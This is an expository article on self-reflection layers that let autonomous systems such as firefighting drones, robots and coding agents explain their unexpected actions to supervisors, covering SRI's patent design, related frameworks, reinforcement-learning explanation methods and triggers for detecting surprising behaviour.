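# Self-reflection layers that explain an autonomous system's unexpected actions

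## What a self-reflection layer is and where the idea comes from

A self-reflection layer is a component that engineers add to an autonomous system, such as a drone, robot or software agent, to explain the system's surprising actions to the people who work with it. The layer keeps a model of the system's behaviour, identifies actions a user would not expect, and explains the circumstances and reasons behind them. It is meant to improve trust and make collaboration smoother. The name comes from a patent application that SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, filed in December 2018. The idea is slightly older and began when SRI's researchers misinterpreted the behaviour of their own agents.

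In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) describe building autonomous agents for mixed teams of people and machines in uncertain, adversarial environments. When an agent suddenly changed course away from its destination, they almost always thought at first that something had gone wrong with it. On inspection they would find a good reason, such as an unforeseen event or a higher-priority task. Displaying the agents' current plans helped somewhat, but the display suited the agents' designers, and the end users who would one day work beside the agents needed something else.

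Their stock example is a firefighting drone. Several drones work under a human supervisor in a landscape where fires start and die out by themselves, a fire can turn out larger or smaller than expected, and groups of people in need of rescue appear and disappear. Suppose one drone is flying to Group 4 but turns halfway and heads for Group 5. It has reordered its rescues because the fire near Group 5 is growing faster than expected, but the supervisor has no access to its sensor readings and sees only a machine leaving people behind. If a message explaining the change arrives before the turn, the supervisor has less cause for alarm and still has time to object.

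### What the terms mean

The patent application *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020) defines an *autonomous system* as a robot, machine or software agent that performs tasks with a high degree of autonomy. Such a system can run for a long time without human intervention, and it uses information about its surroundings to make its own decisions in pursuit of an objective. The application lists spaceflight, household maintenance, waste water treatment, cyber security and AI assistants among the possible uses. The definition is loose enough to include today's language-model agents.

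An *unexpected action* is one that conflicts with what the user expects, given the user's general background knowledge or past dealings with the system. The system may be planning the action, carrying it out or already done with it. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, summarise a formal framework from earlier work that makes the notion sharper. Let M stand for the user's model of how the system works, B for the user's beliefs about the present situation, and T for the action that the user observes. The action needs explaining when M and B together do not account for T. An explanation X is what the user must add to B so that they do:

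M, B + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that what is on the right follows from what is on the left. For the drone, T is the turn towards Group 5. The supervisor's model may be good (drones go first to the people in greatest danger) and still fail to yield T, because the supervisor's beliefs lack one fact, the speed of the fire near Group 5. Sometimes the user instead holds a false belief, such as that this fire is already under control. X then has to replace that belief, because adding to it is not enough.

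An unexpected action is not necessarily an error. Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues made the same point about digital systems in general in *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (2018), noting that users' expectations can be wrong too. Whether an action is an error depends on the task and the facts, while whether it is unexpected depends on what the user had in mind. The drone's turn was unexpected but correct. If a drone relies on an out-of-date map and flies exactly where its supervisor expects, it makes an error that surprises nobody, and a layer that looks only for unexpected actions will not report it.

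The two can also coincide. Suppose the drone turns because a faulty sensor registers a fire that does not exist. The explanation is hardly reassuring, but it is still useful, because a supervisor who reads it and sees on another camera that there is no smoke near Group 5 can identify the fault.

Gervasio and colleagues care about the distinction because a correct action that looks like a mistake hurts a system's perceived reliability just as a real mistake does. They cite psychological research in which people judged the mistakes of computer systems more harshly than those of other people, and in which errors disproportionately reduced a system's perceived reliability. In a team, people who distrust an agent also use it less.

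*Context* means the facts about the situation that the system used in choosing the action, such as its fuel or power level, the terrain, the available routes and the state of a target. *Rationale* means what led from those facts to the action, such as rules, directives, user preferences and optimisation criteria. In Myers and Gervasio's mock-up of a display, an autonomous car has chosen a different route from its usual one, and separate windows show the unexpected route, the rationale and the context. The rationale is that the new route is faster and the car picks whichever route takes the least time. The context is that a distant accident is holding up traffic on the usual road. The drone's message separates the two less clearly. The growing fire is context and the rule that more urgent rescues come first is rationale, but a short message may well omit the rule, so that the supervisor has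 to infer it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They worried that people fail to rely on automation appropriately. Trust guides that reliance when the machine is too complex, or the situation too unusual, to understand completely. Trust should therefore match the system's reliability, and trust that does is called *calibrated trust*. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated in automated driving. A driver who distrusts a capable system keeps control of the car and gives up a safer and more efficient ride, while a driver who overtrusts a system puts everyone on the road at risk.

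SRI's two documents differ a little on this point. Myers and Gervasio write throughout about *improving* trust, and they list as an advantage that users may become confident that the system makes "rational, informed, and optimized decisions". Gervasio and colleagues end the workshop paper with a more careful aim, to show that explanations enable the "appropriate and effective use" of agents. If a layer on a badly built drone met this more careful aim, it would lower the supervisor's trust.

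### The SRI design in outline

Besides the user's screen, the design has three parts: the autonomous system, a reflection unit and an explanation unit. The drone's turn would pass through them like this:

1. The drone selects Group 5 as its next target.
2. The reflection unit, which builds the behaviour model while the drone operates, adds this choice to the model together with the facts and goals behind it.
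3. The explanation unit tests the choice against a set of triggers, which are conditions that mark an action as probably surprising. A change of plan is one of them.
4. If a trigger fires, the unit draws the context and rationale from the model and composes a message.
5. The supervisor's display presents the message, as text or in some other form such as audio or video.
6. The supervisor may approve the decision or overrule it, and the drone can change its action in response.

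Step 3 differs from most earlier designs, which explain an action when someone asks. A supervisor who is watching a large team of drones, or who has other work to do, may not ask in time or may not know there is anything to ask about, so the layer gives a proactive explanation, one that comes without a request and ideally before the action. Gervasio and colleagues add that if the agent uses such messages judiciously, the supervisor also has to ask fewer questions.

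In the abstract, Myers and Gervasio assign the flagging of unexpected actions to the reflection unit, but in the claims, which define what a patent would protect, they assign it to the explanation unit. This division matters less because they allow the units to share hardware and software. In the abstract, an explanation includes both context and rationale, while the main claim requires only one of them. The user's ability to change the action appears in a narrower claim, so a layer that explains an action without letting the user change it would still fit the main claim. The layer can also run remotely. A drone could send its telemetry over a wireless link to a remote computer, which would model the drone's behaviour and write the explanations.

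Gervasio and colleagues' workshop took place in Tokyo on 11 March 2018. SRI filed the patent application on 18 December 2018, with Myers and Gervasio as the inventors, and the US patent office published it on 18 June 2020. The office does not seem to have granted the patent by April 2026. Patent Leaderboard's *Karen L. Myers* lists nine issued patents and its *Melinda Gervasio* lists seven, but neither includes this application. It is unclear whether SRI abandoned it.

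Both lists do contain a similar patent that is easy to mistake for it. SRI filed *Explaining behavior by autonomous devices* (2023) one day earlier, on 17 December 2018, and obtained the patent on 7 March 2023, with Myers and Gervasio among five inventors. It covers a different technique, for devices that run on machine learning. A computer fits a simple model to the device's past actions to predict the next ones. When the predictions stop matching what the device does, the computer marks a change in behaviour and reports which of the device's inputs explain it. This mainly helps programmers diagnose erratic behaviour and retrain the device's model, so it is closer to a debugging tool than to a teammate's explanation.

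### Inform, reconcile, prime

Gervasio and colleagues sort explanations by purpose, and they distinguish three.

Explanations that *inform* describe an agent's goal, how it plans to achieve that goal, and where it is going. They help most when a person is still forming an overall picture of an unfamiliar agent, and they often remain useful afterwards for maintaining existing trust.

Explanations that *reconcile* answer the questions people ask when a system violates their expectations, such as why the drone went to Group 5 instead of Group 4. They work best before the consequences of the decision become visible, because they can then prevent the surprise and leave time to change the plan. For example, a supervisor who hears that a drone is about to divert to a growing fire could send it on to its original target and assign another drone to the fire.

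Explanations that *prime* prepare a person to help. An agent with low confidence in its best option can explain why it needs help and ask the supervisor to confirm or override that option.

The self-reflection layer serves reconciliation by comparing what the system did with what the user would have expected. A system needs only an accurate account of itself to inform the user, because the user supplies the question. It needs a measure of its own doubt to prime the user, but that doubt is a poor guide to whether the user will be surprised. A drone can be fully confident in its turn towards Group 5 and still alarm the person in charge. Gervasio and colleagues chose to concentrate on proactive explanations that reconcile, and they regard a four-person study in mid-2017 as partly validating that choice.

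### Similar designs

Programs that explain themselves date back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reached conclusions by chaining together rules that people had written. MYCIN, the best known, helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs for patients with bacterial blood infections or meningitis. A doctor could ask how the program had reached a conclusion or why it needed a particular piece of information, and it would cite the rules involved. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give as a motive that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

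MYCIN explained its advice by citing the same rules it had used to reach it, an advantage many later systems lack. But it gave explanations only when asked, and its behaviour was simpler to explain, because a consultation leads to a recommendation and the doctor is present throughout. A drone's choice is one step in a long sequence towards a goal, and it can concern anything from overall strategy to a single movement. The drone's supervisor may want an explanation before, during or after the event.

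Drechsler and colleagues propose a design with almost the same name as SRI's, a *self-explanation layer* that sits on top of a digital system such as a factory robot. Engineers usually build an abstract model of a system while designing it and discard the model once the system is in use. Drechsler and colleagues would keep a simplified version at run time, in which "motor turns forward with high speed" replaces the exact value of every signal that drives the motor. The layer monitors events in the system and uses the model to link each one to its causes, which are either earlier events or a requirement in the specification. It stores the resulting cause-effect chains for users to consult. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot assembles gear boxes beside a human worker and stops its arms if the worker enters a safety zone. A screen already shows the worker the zones, and a fully self-explaining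 robot could also explain why an arm had stopped.

Unlike SRI's design, this one lets engineers check automatically, before deployment, whether every observable action has an explanation attached, because the explanations rest on a formal specification. But somebody has to write that specification, and Drechsler and colleagues leave neural networks and other learned components for future work. Limited memory also forces the layer to cut old causal chains, so a user may learn which state caused an action but not how the system got into that state. The layer also has no step that singles out surprising actions. It attaches explanations to events whether or not they are surprising, and users have to look them up themselves.

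Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, put that missing step into a general scheme. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls physical processes, and the scheme, MAB-EX, adapts a loop that IBM had devised for systems that adjust themselves. Its name abbreviates four phases:

- *Monitor*: collect sensor data, the controller's commands and possibly the user's own behaviour.
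- *Analyse*: work out whether anyone needs an explanation, either because a person has asked or because the system deviates from its earlier behaviour. A change that the user has just brought about may not count.
- *Build*: look up the likely causes in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions.
- *EXplain*: put the result into a form that suits the recipient, since an engineer and a passenger want different details.

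In their worked example, a car must stop before roadworks although the obstacle is in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. The explanation is that another car, which the driver may not see yet, is coming through the narrow stretch, and that an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. If the driver asks why the emergency vehicle has priority, the component can search past states for the event that gave it priority.

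MAB-EX gives more attention to the recipient than SRI's design does, and it includes a part that learns. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather that the explanation model does not cover, the system cannot explain the manoeuvre until an expert or a learning algorithm has extended the model. MAB-EX is weaker at recognising when an action will surprise someone. In the worked example, the designers set up the analysis phase to recognise only one situation, in which a car approaches on a particular lane and the controller refuses it entry. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest some general signs, such as irregular sensor data or contradictory commands, but do not develop them. SRI's triggers go further, because each one is based on a specific expectation that a user is likely to have.

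Later researchers have mostly treated MAB-EX as a framework and filled in its parts. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022), for example, focuses on constructing the models that the build phase needs.

The same work points out that engineers can add such a layer to an existing system, and that building explanations at run time is most useful where nobody can predict every situation that will need one. The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers further extensions, including one in which a digital twin, a running virtual copy of the system, generates the explanations.

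Working implementations have taken longer to develop. Dominik and Drechsler find that approaches to self-explanation still "remain at a high level", often with no clear steps for building them. Their examples include MAB-EX and the 2018 self-explanation layer, which Drechsler co-authored.

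## How the layer records what the system did and why

The layer can explain the drone's turn to the supervisor only from what it stored when the drone made the decision or what it can reconstruct afterwards. Both depend on how the drone makes decisions. A planner that works through explicit goals and rules can save its reasons as it goes, while a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements has no explicit reasons to save. A language-model agent writes a great deal about its reasons, but that text is only the agent's own account.

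### The record of a planning system

Myers and Gervasio describe the behaviour model as *declarative*, which means that it consists of explicit statements that other software can look up. The model suits a system built around four elements:

- *Tasks* are objectives. A person or another machine can assign them, or the system can adopt them itself.
- *Plays* are strategies for achieving a task. A play breaks down into concrete actions, and it has variables, such as altitude, that the system fills in to suit the situation.
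- *Actions* either do something in the physical world or change the system's internal state, for example its list of tasks.
- *Roles* are the positions to fill in a play for several machines, such as a leader and its followers.

For each task, the model stores the task's origin and the conditions and other commitments that led the system to adopt, change or drop it. It keeps the plays the system considered but did not use, and classes every play as unsuitable, acceptable, preferred or selected. Each candidate for a role gets a score for how well it fits. The model links each action to the play and task it serves. It also stores relevant facts about the system and its surroundings, and the source of any change in them.

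Myers and Gervasio give no complete example, so the record below is an invented one that uses their categories. In it, Drone 3 is on its way to put out Fire 32 when it diverts to Fire 47.

| Entry | What the model stores | Reason | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task adopted | Extinguish Fire 47 | It is growing faster than forecast, 400 m from a group awaiting rescue | Drone 3's own decision, 14:06 |
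| Task changed | Extinguish Fire 32 later | Drone 3 has water for one fire, and fires near people come first | Supervisor's standing rule |
| External context | Fire 47 has doubled in width in four minutes; wind from the south-west | Bears on priority and on the direction of approach | Thermal camera; weather feed |
| Internal context | Tank full, battery at 62% | Enough for one drop and the flight to base | Onboard gauges |
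| Play: selected | Two-drone attack, with one drone dropping water and one observing | Smoke hides the fire's edge from a low-flying drone | Mission playbook |
| Play: preferred | Three-drone attack | Ranks highest, but the third drone is 20 minutes away | Mission playbook; drone positions |
| Play: acceptable | Single-drone drop | Feasible, but less accurate in smoke | Mission playbook |
| Play: unsuitable | Line of fire retardant | No drone nearby carries retardant | Equipment list |
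| Play adapted | Approach from the south-west at 60 m | Keeps Drone 3 upwind of the smoke | Weather feed |
| Roles | Water drop: Drone 3 (0.86), ahead of Drone 8 (0.41). Observer: Drone 8 (0.78) | Drone 8's tank is nearly empty | Status messages |
| Action | Turn to heading 045° at 14:07 | First step of the two-drone attack on Fire 47 | Flight controller |

A message such as "Diverting to Fire 47 before Fire 32 because Fire 47 is growing faster than expected" needs only a few of these entries. The others let the layer answer follow-up questions. If the supervisor asks why Drone 8 did not go instead, the answer is in the role scores. A list of executed actions would not include this, because rejecting Drone 8 was not an executed action.

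The model stores the constraints and preferences as they stood when the drone acted. If the wind has turned by 14:20, a layer that worked out the reasons afresh might infer that the drone should have approached from the north. When the facts are in doubt, the source column shows the supervisor which instrument to check. Here, all the evidence of the fire's growth comes from one thermal camera.

In 2018, Gervasio and colleagues were testing a controller of this kind that chose its plays from a fixed playbook. They looked for roles assigned to poorly suited machines. A worse fit was a stronger reason to offer an explanation without being asked.

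A record of the planner's own reasons is the most informative kind a layer can have, because the planner used those reasons to make the decision, just as MYCIN used its rules. But engineers must build the planner around tasks and plays from the start, or rebuild it.

### Statistics of past actions

The patent application also covers a simpler behaviour model, based on statistical analysis of the system's past actions. Suppose that on 50 earlier flights, a second fire appeared while the drone was flying to the first. The drone kept going on 47 of those flights and turned away on the other three, or 6%, which may be rare enough for the layer to mark a turn as unexpected. The layer needs only the drone's performance logs for this, not access to its decision process.

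Whether an action looks unusual depends on which past situations count as similar, and that is hard to define. Myers and Gervasio call for "semantic models for situation similarity" but do not develop them. If every flight with two fires counts as similar, the drone's turn looks odd. If only flights with a fast-growing fire near people count, there may be just three, and the drone may have turned on all of them, which would make the turn normal.

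Counts also cannot show why the drone acted. The layer might detect that all three earlier turns involved fast-growing fires, but those fires were also near people, and the counts do not show which fact made the drone turn. One of Myers and Gervasio's sample messages for a departure from past behaviour is "Aborting rescue mission because of engine fire." Statistics can establish that the drone rarely aborts a mission, but the layer needs another source of information to identify the engine fire as the reason.

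### Learned policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) points out that a trained agent may assign a higher value to one action than to another but have no record of why. Delayed rewards make this worse. Training spreads the reward for an outcome, such as a rescue, back over the earlier moves that made it possible, so a crucial move may have brought no reward of its own.

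One way to recover something is to change what the agent did and see what happens. Gervasio and colleagues tried this on an agent in a gridworld, a simple map made of squares. They altered a path that the agent had taken and looked for points where a small change of action led to a very different outcome. Their workshop paper does not go into the procedure, but Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, work out a similar one in full:

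1. Run the agent up to time *t* and save the state of the simulation.
2. Let it continue as usual and add up its rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less.
3. Return to the saved state, replace the next *n* actions with random ones, and then let the policy take over again. Do this many times and average the total reward.
4. Subtract this average from the total in step 2.

They call the quantity that this procedure estimates *true criticality*:

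c(t, n; π) = E<sub>π</sub>[R] − E<sub>π′</sub>[R]

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is the same policy with *n* random actions inserted at time *t*, R is the total reward from that time on, and E is the expected value. In the video game Pong, criticality is close to zero while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct a bad move. It is high when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

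The procedure samples random actions because trying every sequence is usually impractical. With four possible actions and *n* = 10, there are more than a million sequences. Even with sampling, the procedure is normally too slow to run live, so Grushin and colleagues pair it with a quick substitute, such as the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions, and use earlier simulations to learn how the two relate. From this they derive a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before its loss exceeds a set limit. In the game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred when its safety margin was in the lowest 5%. The margin is therefore a good guide to when a supervisor should be watching, but it does not explain why the agent chose as it did.

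Sequeira and Gervasio, both at SRI, take another approach, called *interestingness* analysis. The agent counts how often it has met each situation, taken each action there and seen each result. They use these counts and the agent's value estimates to pick out situations that could help a person understand the agent. These include situations that are very common or very rare, and those the agent values more, or less, than any it could reach from there.

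Their measure of *execution certainty* shows how this works. Suppose the drone can continue, divert, wait or return to base.

1. Count how often the drone has met the situation, and how often it chose each action there.
2. Divide to get the share p(a) of each action.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which grows as the choices become more evenly spread.
4. Divide by ln N, where N is the number of possible actions, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

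If the drone continued 97 times out of 100 and took each of the other three actions once, the result is 0.12, and its behaviour is easy to predict. If the counts are 40, 30, 20 and 10, the result is 0.92, and the drone has no usual action for a turn to depart from.

Agents try many things while learning, so counts from training can make a situation look uncertain even when the finished policy always does the same thing there. Training counts help designers find the parts of a task that were hard to learn, but counts from after training are a better basis for explaining what the drone did today.

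Sequeira and Gervasio say that these results are not explanations, only material that helps people interpret an agent. For example, they trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200. In 2,000 test games, the agent with the larger penalty never died in the river, but it also never got past the first level. Its value estimates could show that it avoids the river, but not that the penalty was badly chosen, which someone trying to fix the agent would need to know.

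In a later toolkit, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, extend the analysis to policies that run on neural networks. Each measure is now a number between −1 and 1 for every time step. None of them uses later data, so a layer could compute them during the task. The measure closest to a layer's needs is *incongruity*, which compares what the agent expected with what it got:

I(t) = r<sub>t</sub> + γV(s<sub>t</sub>) − V(s<sub>t−1</sub>)

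V is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the drone's estimate was 80, and a moment later it has received no reward and its estimate is 50. With γ = 0.99, the incongruity is −30.5 before scaling, which means things have gone worse than expected. The toolkit uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to estimate which elements of the task contributed most to an unusual value. Of these analyses, this one comes closest to supplying context.

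A related SRI method changes the situation instead of the action. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) trains a generative model to produce plausible situations that resemble the real one but lead to a different outcome. For the drone, this might be the same scene with the fire spreading more slowly, in which it would have flown on.

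Other researchers replace the policy with a simpler model that people can read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent and then bases its explanations on the tree. These explanations describe how the tree reaches a decision, which may differ from how the agent does.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows how much a simplified model can differ from the original. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a decision tree chose the same action as one learned policy in 78.0% of situations, but earned only 45.6% of the policy's reward when it flew the craft. A logistic regression model agreed with the policy less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned 198.4% of its reward. That higher reward does not make it a better record of the policy, because it still chose a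 different action in more than a quarter of situations. Overall agreement also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Unexpected actions are often rare, so a model can get most of them wrong and still score well on average.

### Predicting the system's own performance

A layer can also record the system's predicted chance of success. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) describe such a system, which they built at Tufts University for Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm that collects parts for assembly. The robot keeps a success rate for each action and multiplies the rates to predict whether a plan will work. If driving to a part succeeds 99% of the time, reaching for it 98% and closing the gripper 99%, the plan's chance is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.96. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the rates is an approximation, because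 it treats the steps as independent when an early step is often meant to make a later one easier.

The robot has several sets of success rates, one for normal operation and others for faults such as a power failure or a jammed gripper. It compares its latest results with each set and switches to the one that fits best. In one demonstration, the researchers secretly blocked the gripper with a piece of plastic. The robot drove to a screw and reached for it successfully, which was consistent with both normal operation and a jam. When the gripper then failed to close, a jam became the more likely explanation. The robot's estimated chance of grabbing the top of a gearbox fell from 0.99 to 0, although it had not tried to grab one since the fault. In another demonstration with the same fault, a person told the robot to pick up a tray, and it replied that it couldn't but could scoop the tray up instead.

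That reply is a proactive explanation of a change of plan, and it comes directly from the record. But the robot can name the jam only because someone had recorded and labelled an earlier one. If a new kind of fault occurs, the robot gets a new set of results but has no name for it.

In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a robot compares its predictions with its observations during a task. Before setting out, it simulates the task and stores how likely each observation is at each step. Suppose it expects to see no craters with probability 0.60, one with 0.30, two with 0.07 and three with 0.03. The *surprise index* of an observation is the total probability of all less likely observations. Seeing one crater scores 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. Seeing two scores 0.03, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so the robot simulates the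 rest of the task again and reports its new confidence to the operator. In a simulation where the obstacles moved without the robot's knowledge, robots with this check completed significantly more deliveries than robots that assessed their chances only at the start.

Both systems detect when events differ from what the robot predicted, but the user may have expected something different. If a technician jams the gripper in front of the supervisor, the failure contradicts the robot's prediction but doesn't surprise either person.

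### Explanations between subsystems

These records all treat the system as one decision-maker, but a real drone or car has separate parts for seeing, planning and steering. In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) argues that explaining one part in isolation fails for such machines. In Gilpin's design, each subsystem justifies its behaviour to the others in a shared symbolic language, giving its reasons and the facts they depend on. The system then links these explanations into a mostly causal chain for the user. For the drone, the chain might run from the camera's growth reading to the planner's new priority, then to the turn.

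The internal exchange can also catch a problem before anyone needs an explanation. If the camera subsystem reports a growing fire and a temperature sensor overhead registers nothing unusual, the conflict is visible before the drone turns. Gilpin had applied earlier versions of these ideas to self-driving cars, but the 2023 paper outlines a research programme and reports no new test.

### Plan, log and self-report

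An agent that runs on a language model usually has no declarative behaviour model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that a coding agent leaves instead.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated plan | What the agent intends to do, as prose or as a task list | The agent, before and during the work |
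| Action log | Every executed tool call and its target, such as a file or a command | The surrounding software, as each call happens |
| Self-report | What the agent did and what came of it | The agent, in its final message |

The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but not the action log. The log is good evidence of what happened, but it contains no reasons. If the agent deletes a file, the log records only the command and the file's name. Any reason has to come from the plan or the self-report, where the model is describing its own behaviour, and self-reports leave out most of the logged actions.

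The layer cannot rely on the agent's private reasoning to explain its actions. In the 5,851 real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 670 (11.5%) contained any recorded reasoning. The typical entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the entries were summaries of the reasoning.

In 535 sessions the agent produced both a task list and a prose plan, and the two matched poorly, with an average agreement of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. A layer that flags departures from the plan could therefore give different warnings depending on which one it uses. The layer would do best to take the actions from the log and treat the agent's stated reasons as claims that need checking.

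### Missing factors and the cost of recording

The layer's records omit any factor that the system does not measure. In another of their demonstrations, Thierauf and colleagues cut the power to the robot's motors but left its sensors and computers running. When asked for the probability that it could drive to the screw, the robot answered 1.0. It switched to the set of results for a power failure only after several commands had failed, and it still had no direct measurement of the cut. Conlon and colleagues' robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view, so a failing wheel alone would not have triggered a new assessment.

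A record can also include the factor that caused an action without identifying it as the cause. If a coding agent changes its approach because of a comment in a file, the log shows that the agent opened that file and dozens of others, but not that the comment mattered. A planner's record is better here because it links each reason to a choice, but it covers only the kinds of reason that its engineers thought to include.

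Recording more helps, but the records take more work to check and can take more computing to produce. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions containing nearly 2.7 million transcript entries, about 460 per session, and cite user studies in which people found basic action traces cumbersome to check. Measuring criticality takes a lot of computing because it requires simulating the future many times. Conlon and colleagues save onboard computing by reassessing only after a surprising observation. A remote computer could do the modelling instead, but a drone fighting a fire may lose its link to that computer just when it changes its plan.

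## Spotting unexpected actions with general rules

To predict whether a supervisor will find the drone's action surprising, the layer needs some idea of what the supervisor expects, as well as a record of what the drone did and why. It could model the supervisor in detail, including their goals and how they communicate, but engineers would have to collect a great deal of information and start again with every new person.

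Gervasio and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming a cooperative team in which people and machines share objectives. They then use common sense to work out what any sensible teammate would expect. For example, a drone should behave as it did last time, follow its instructions and head for its destination. They call such assumptions *expectation norms*, and the layer prepares an explanation when an action breaks one.

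The norms work from the first day with a new supervisor. But they produce the same result for a novice and for someone with ten years' experience, and they leave out expectations specific to a particular job. In SRI's small 2017 study, participants expected the drones to deal with every fire and every stranded group, and strongly preferred saving people to putting out fires. No general norm covers that, so someone has to add it as a preference.

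SRI's researchers drew on an older traffic service that also relied on a very simple picture of its users. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes JamBayes, which forecast congestion around Seattle for more than 2,500 people. Its forecasts used road sensors, accident reports, sports fixtures and weather. Its model of a typical commuter contained only the usual state of each of 22 bottlenecks for every 15 minutes of the week, adjusted for weather and holidays. If that model gave the current traffic a probability of 10% or less, the map showed an exclamation mark. A jam early on a Sunday afternoon could trigger one, as could an empty road in rush hour.

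Keeping the two models separate matters because a jam after a baseball game may be easy to predict from the full data but still surprise a commuter who doesn't follow baseball. Horvitz and colleagues left validating the commuter model to later work, so the 10% limit was a guess about what surprises people.

### The seven triggers

SRI's list has seven triggers, each tied to one norm. Gervasio and colleagues only sketch how a system might detect most of them, so the checks in this table include some details they didn't specify. The quoted messages are SRI's.

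| Trigger | Expectation broken | Data needed | Possible check | Message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departure from past behaviour | The drone will act as it did in similar situations | Logs of past actions; a measure of similarity | Is this action rare among similar cases? | Admit the departure and give the reason: "Aborting rescue mission because of engine fire." |
| Unusual situation | Operations are normal | How often each situation occurs | Is the situation itself rare? | Describe it: drones do not normally fight fires with civilians on board, but fire is blocking Drone 17's way out during an urgent evacuation |
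| Information the user lacks | The drone and the user know the same facts | What the user's display has shown | Would the drone choose differently without its extra facts? | Give the missing fact and the criterion, as Google Maps does when it justifies an odd route by current traffic |
| Violated preference | The drone will follow stated preferences | The preferences and all the options | Would the preferences alone select another action? | "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds." |
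| Options with equivalent effects | The drone will take the obvious option | Predicted results of each option | Do the options differ a lot but their results hardly at all? | Mention the alternative: Fire 47 comes first, but starting with Fire 32 would work just as well |
| Change of plan | The drone will keep to its plan or, if no plan is shared, to its course and target | The plan, or the recent course and target | Has the target or course changed significantly? | "Diverting to rescue newly detected group." |
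| Indirect route | The drone will move towards its goal | The real destination and the course so far | Does the course point somewhere else? | "New task to retrieve equipment from supply depot." |

A departure from past behaviour is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the drone has been in 60 similar situations and turned away in three. The probability of a turn is 3/60, or 5%. Its *surprisal*, a standard measure of improbability, is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. (Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit.) A 10% limit like the one in JamBayes corresponds to 3.3 bits, so the turn would count as surprising.

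But with only 60 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the drone's underlying rate runs from about 2% to 14%, so the rate could be above or below the limit. An action the drone has never taken gets an estimated probability of zero, which makes its surprisal infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case for each possible action. With four possible actions, an action that occurred in none of the 60 cases then gets a probability of 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits.

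Rarity alone can also mislead. If a drone chooses among 30 equally good landing spots, each has a probability of 3.3% and a surprisal of 4.9 bits. That is higher than the surprisal of the turn, yet none of the spots would startle anyone. The layer can correct for this by comparing an action's surprisal with the average for that situation. For the landing spots, the average is also 4.9 bits, so no choice stands out. For the drone that flew on 57 times out of 60, the average is only 0.3 bits, and the turn is 4 bits above it.

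The drone may respond to an unusual situation the way it always does, but still surprise a supervisor who has never seen that situation. The layer therefore has to measure how rare the situation is instead of how rare the action is. SRI's engine-fire message could fit either trigger, because rescue missions are rarely aborted and engine fires are also rare, although aborting is presumably normal when there is a fire.

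A drone almost always has sensor readings that its supervisor has not seen, so a layer that reported every case of unshared information would send messages constantly. A better check would rerun the decision using only the facts on the supervisor's screen. If the drone would then have flown on to Group 4, the reading missing from the screen explains the mismatch and belongs in the message. The check still assumes that the supervisor has noticed everything on the screen. Myers and Gervasio claim that an explanation for this trigger includes both context and rationale.

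The most fully described check looks for violated preferences. The layer works out which available action the drone would have chosen based only on the user's preferences, and flags the actual choice if it differs. For example, suppose a supervisor's preferences give a route 6 points for avoiding the no-fly zone and up to 4 for speed. The drone can take either of two routes, but one crosses a ridge with dangerous winds.

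| Route | No-fly zone | Time | Points | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the ridge | Avoids it (6) | 8 minutes (3) | 9 | 75 km/h |
| Through the valley | Crosses it (0) | 6 minutes (4) | 4 | 20 km/h |

Based on the preferences alone, the drone would take the ridge, but it takes the valley, so the layer generates an explanation. The 5-point gap also roughly measures how odd the choice will look. A gap of half a point might not justify a message.

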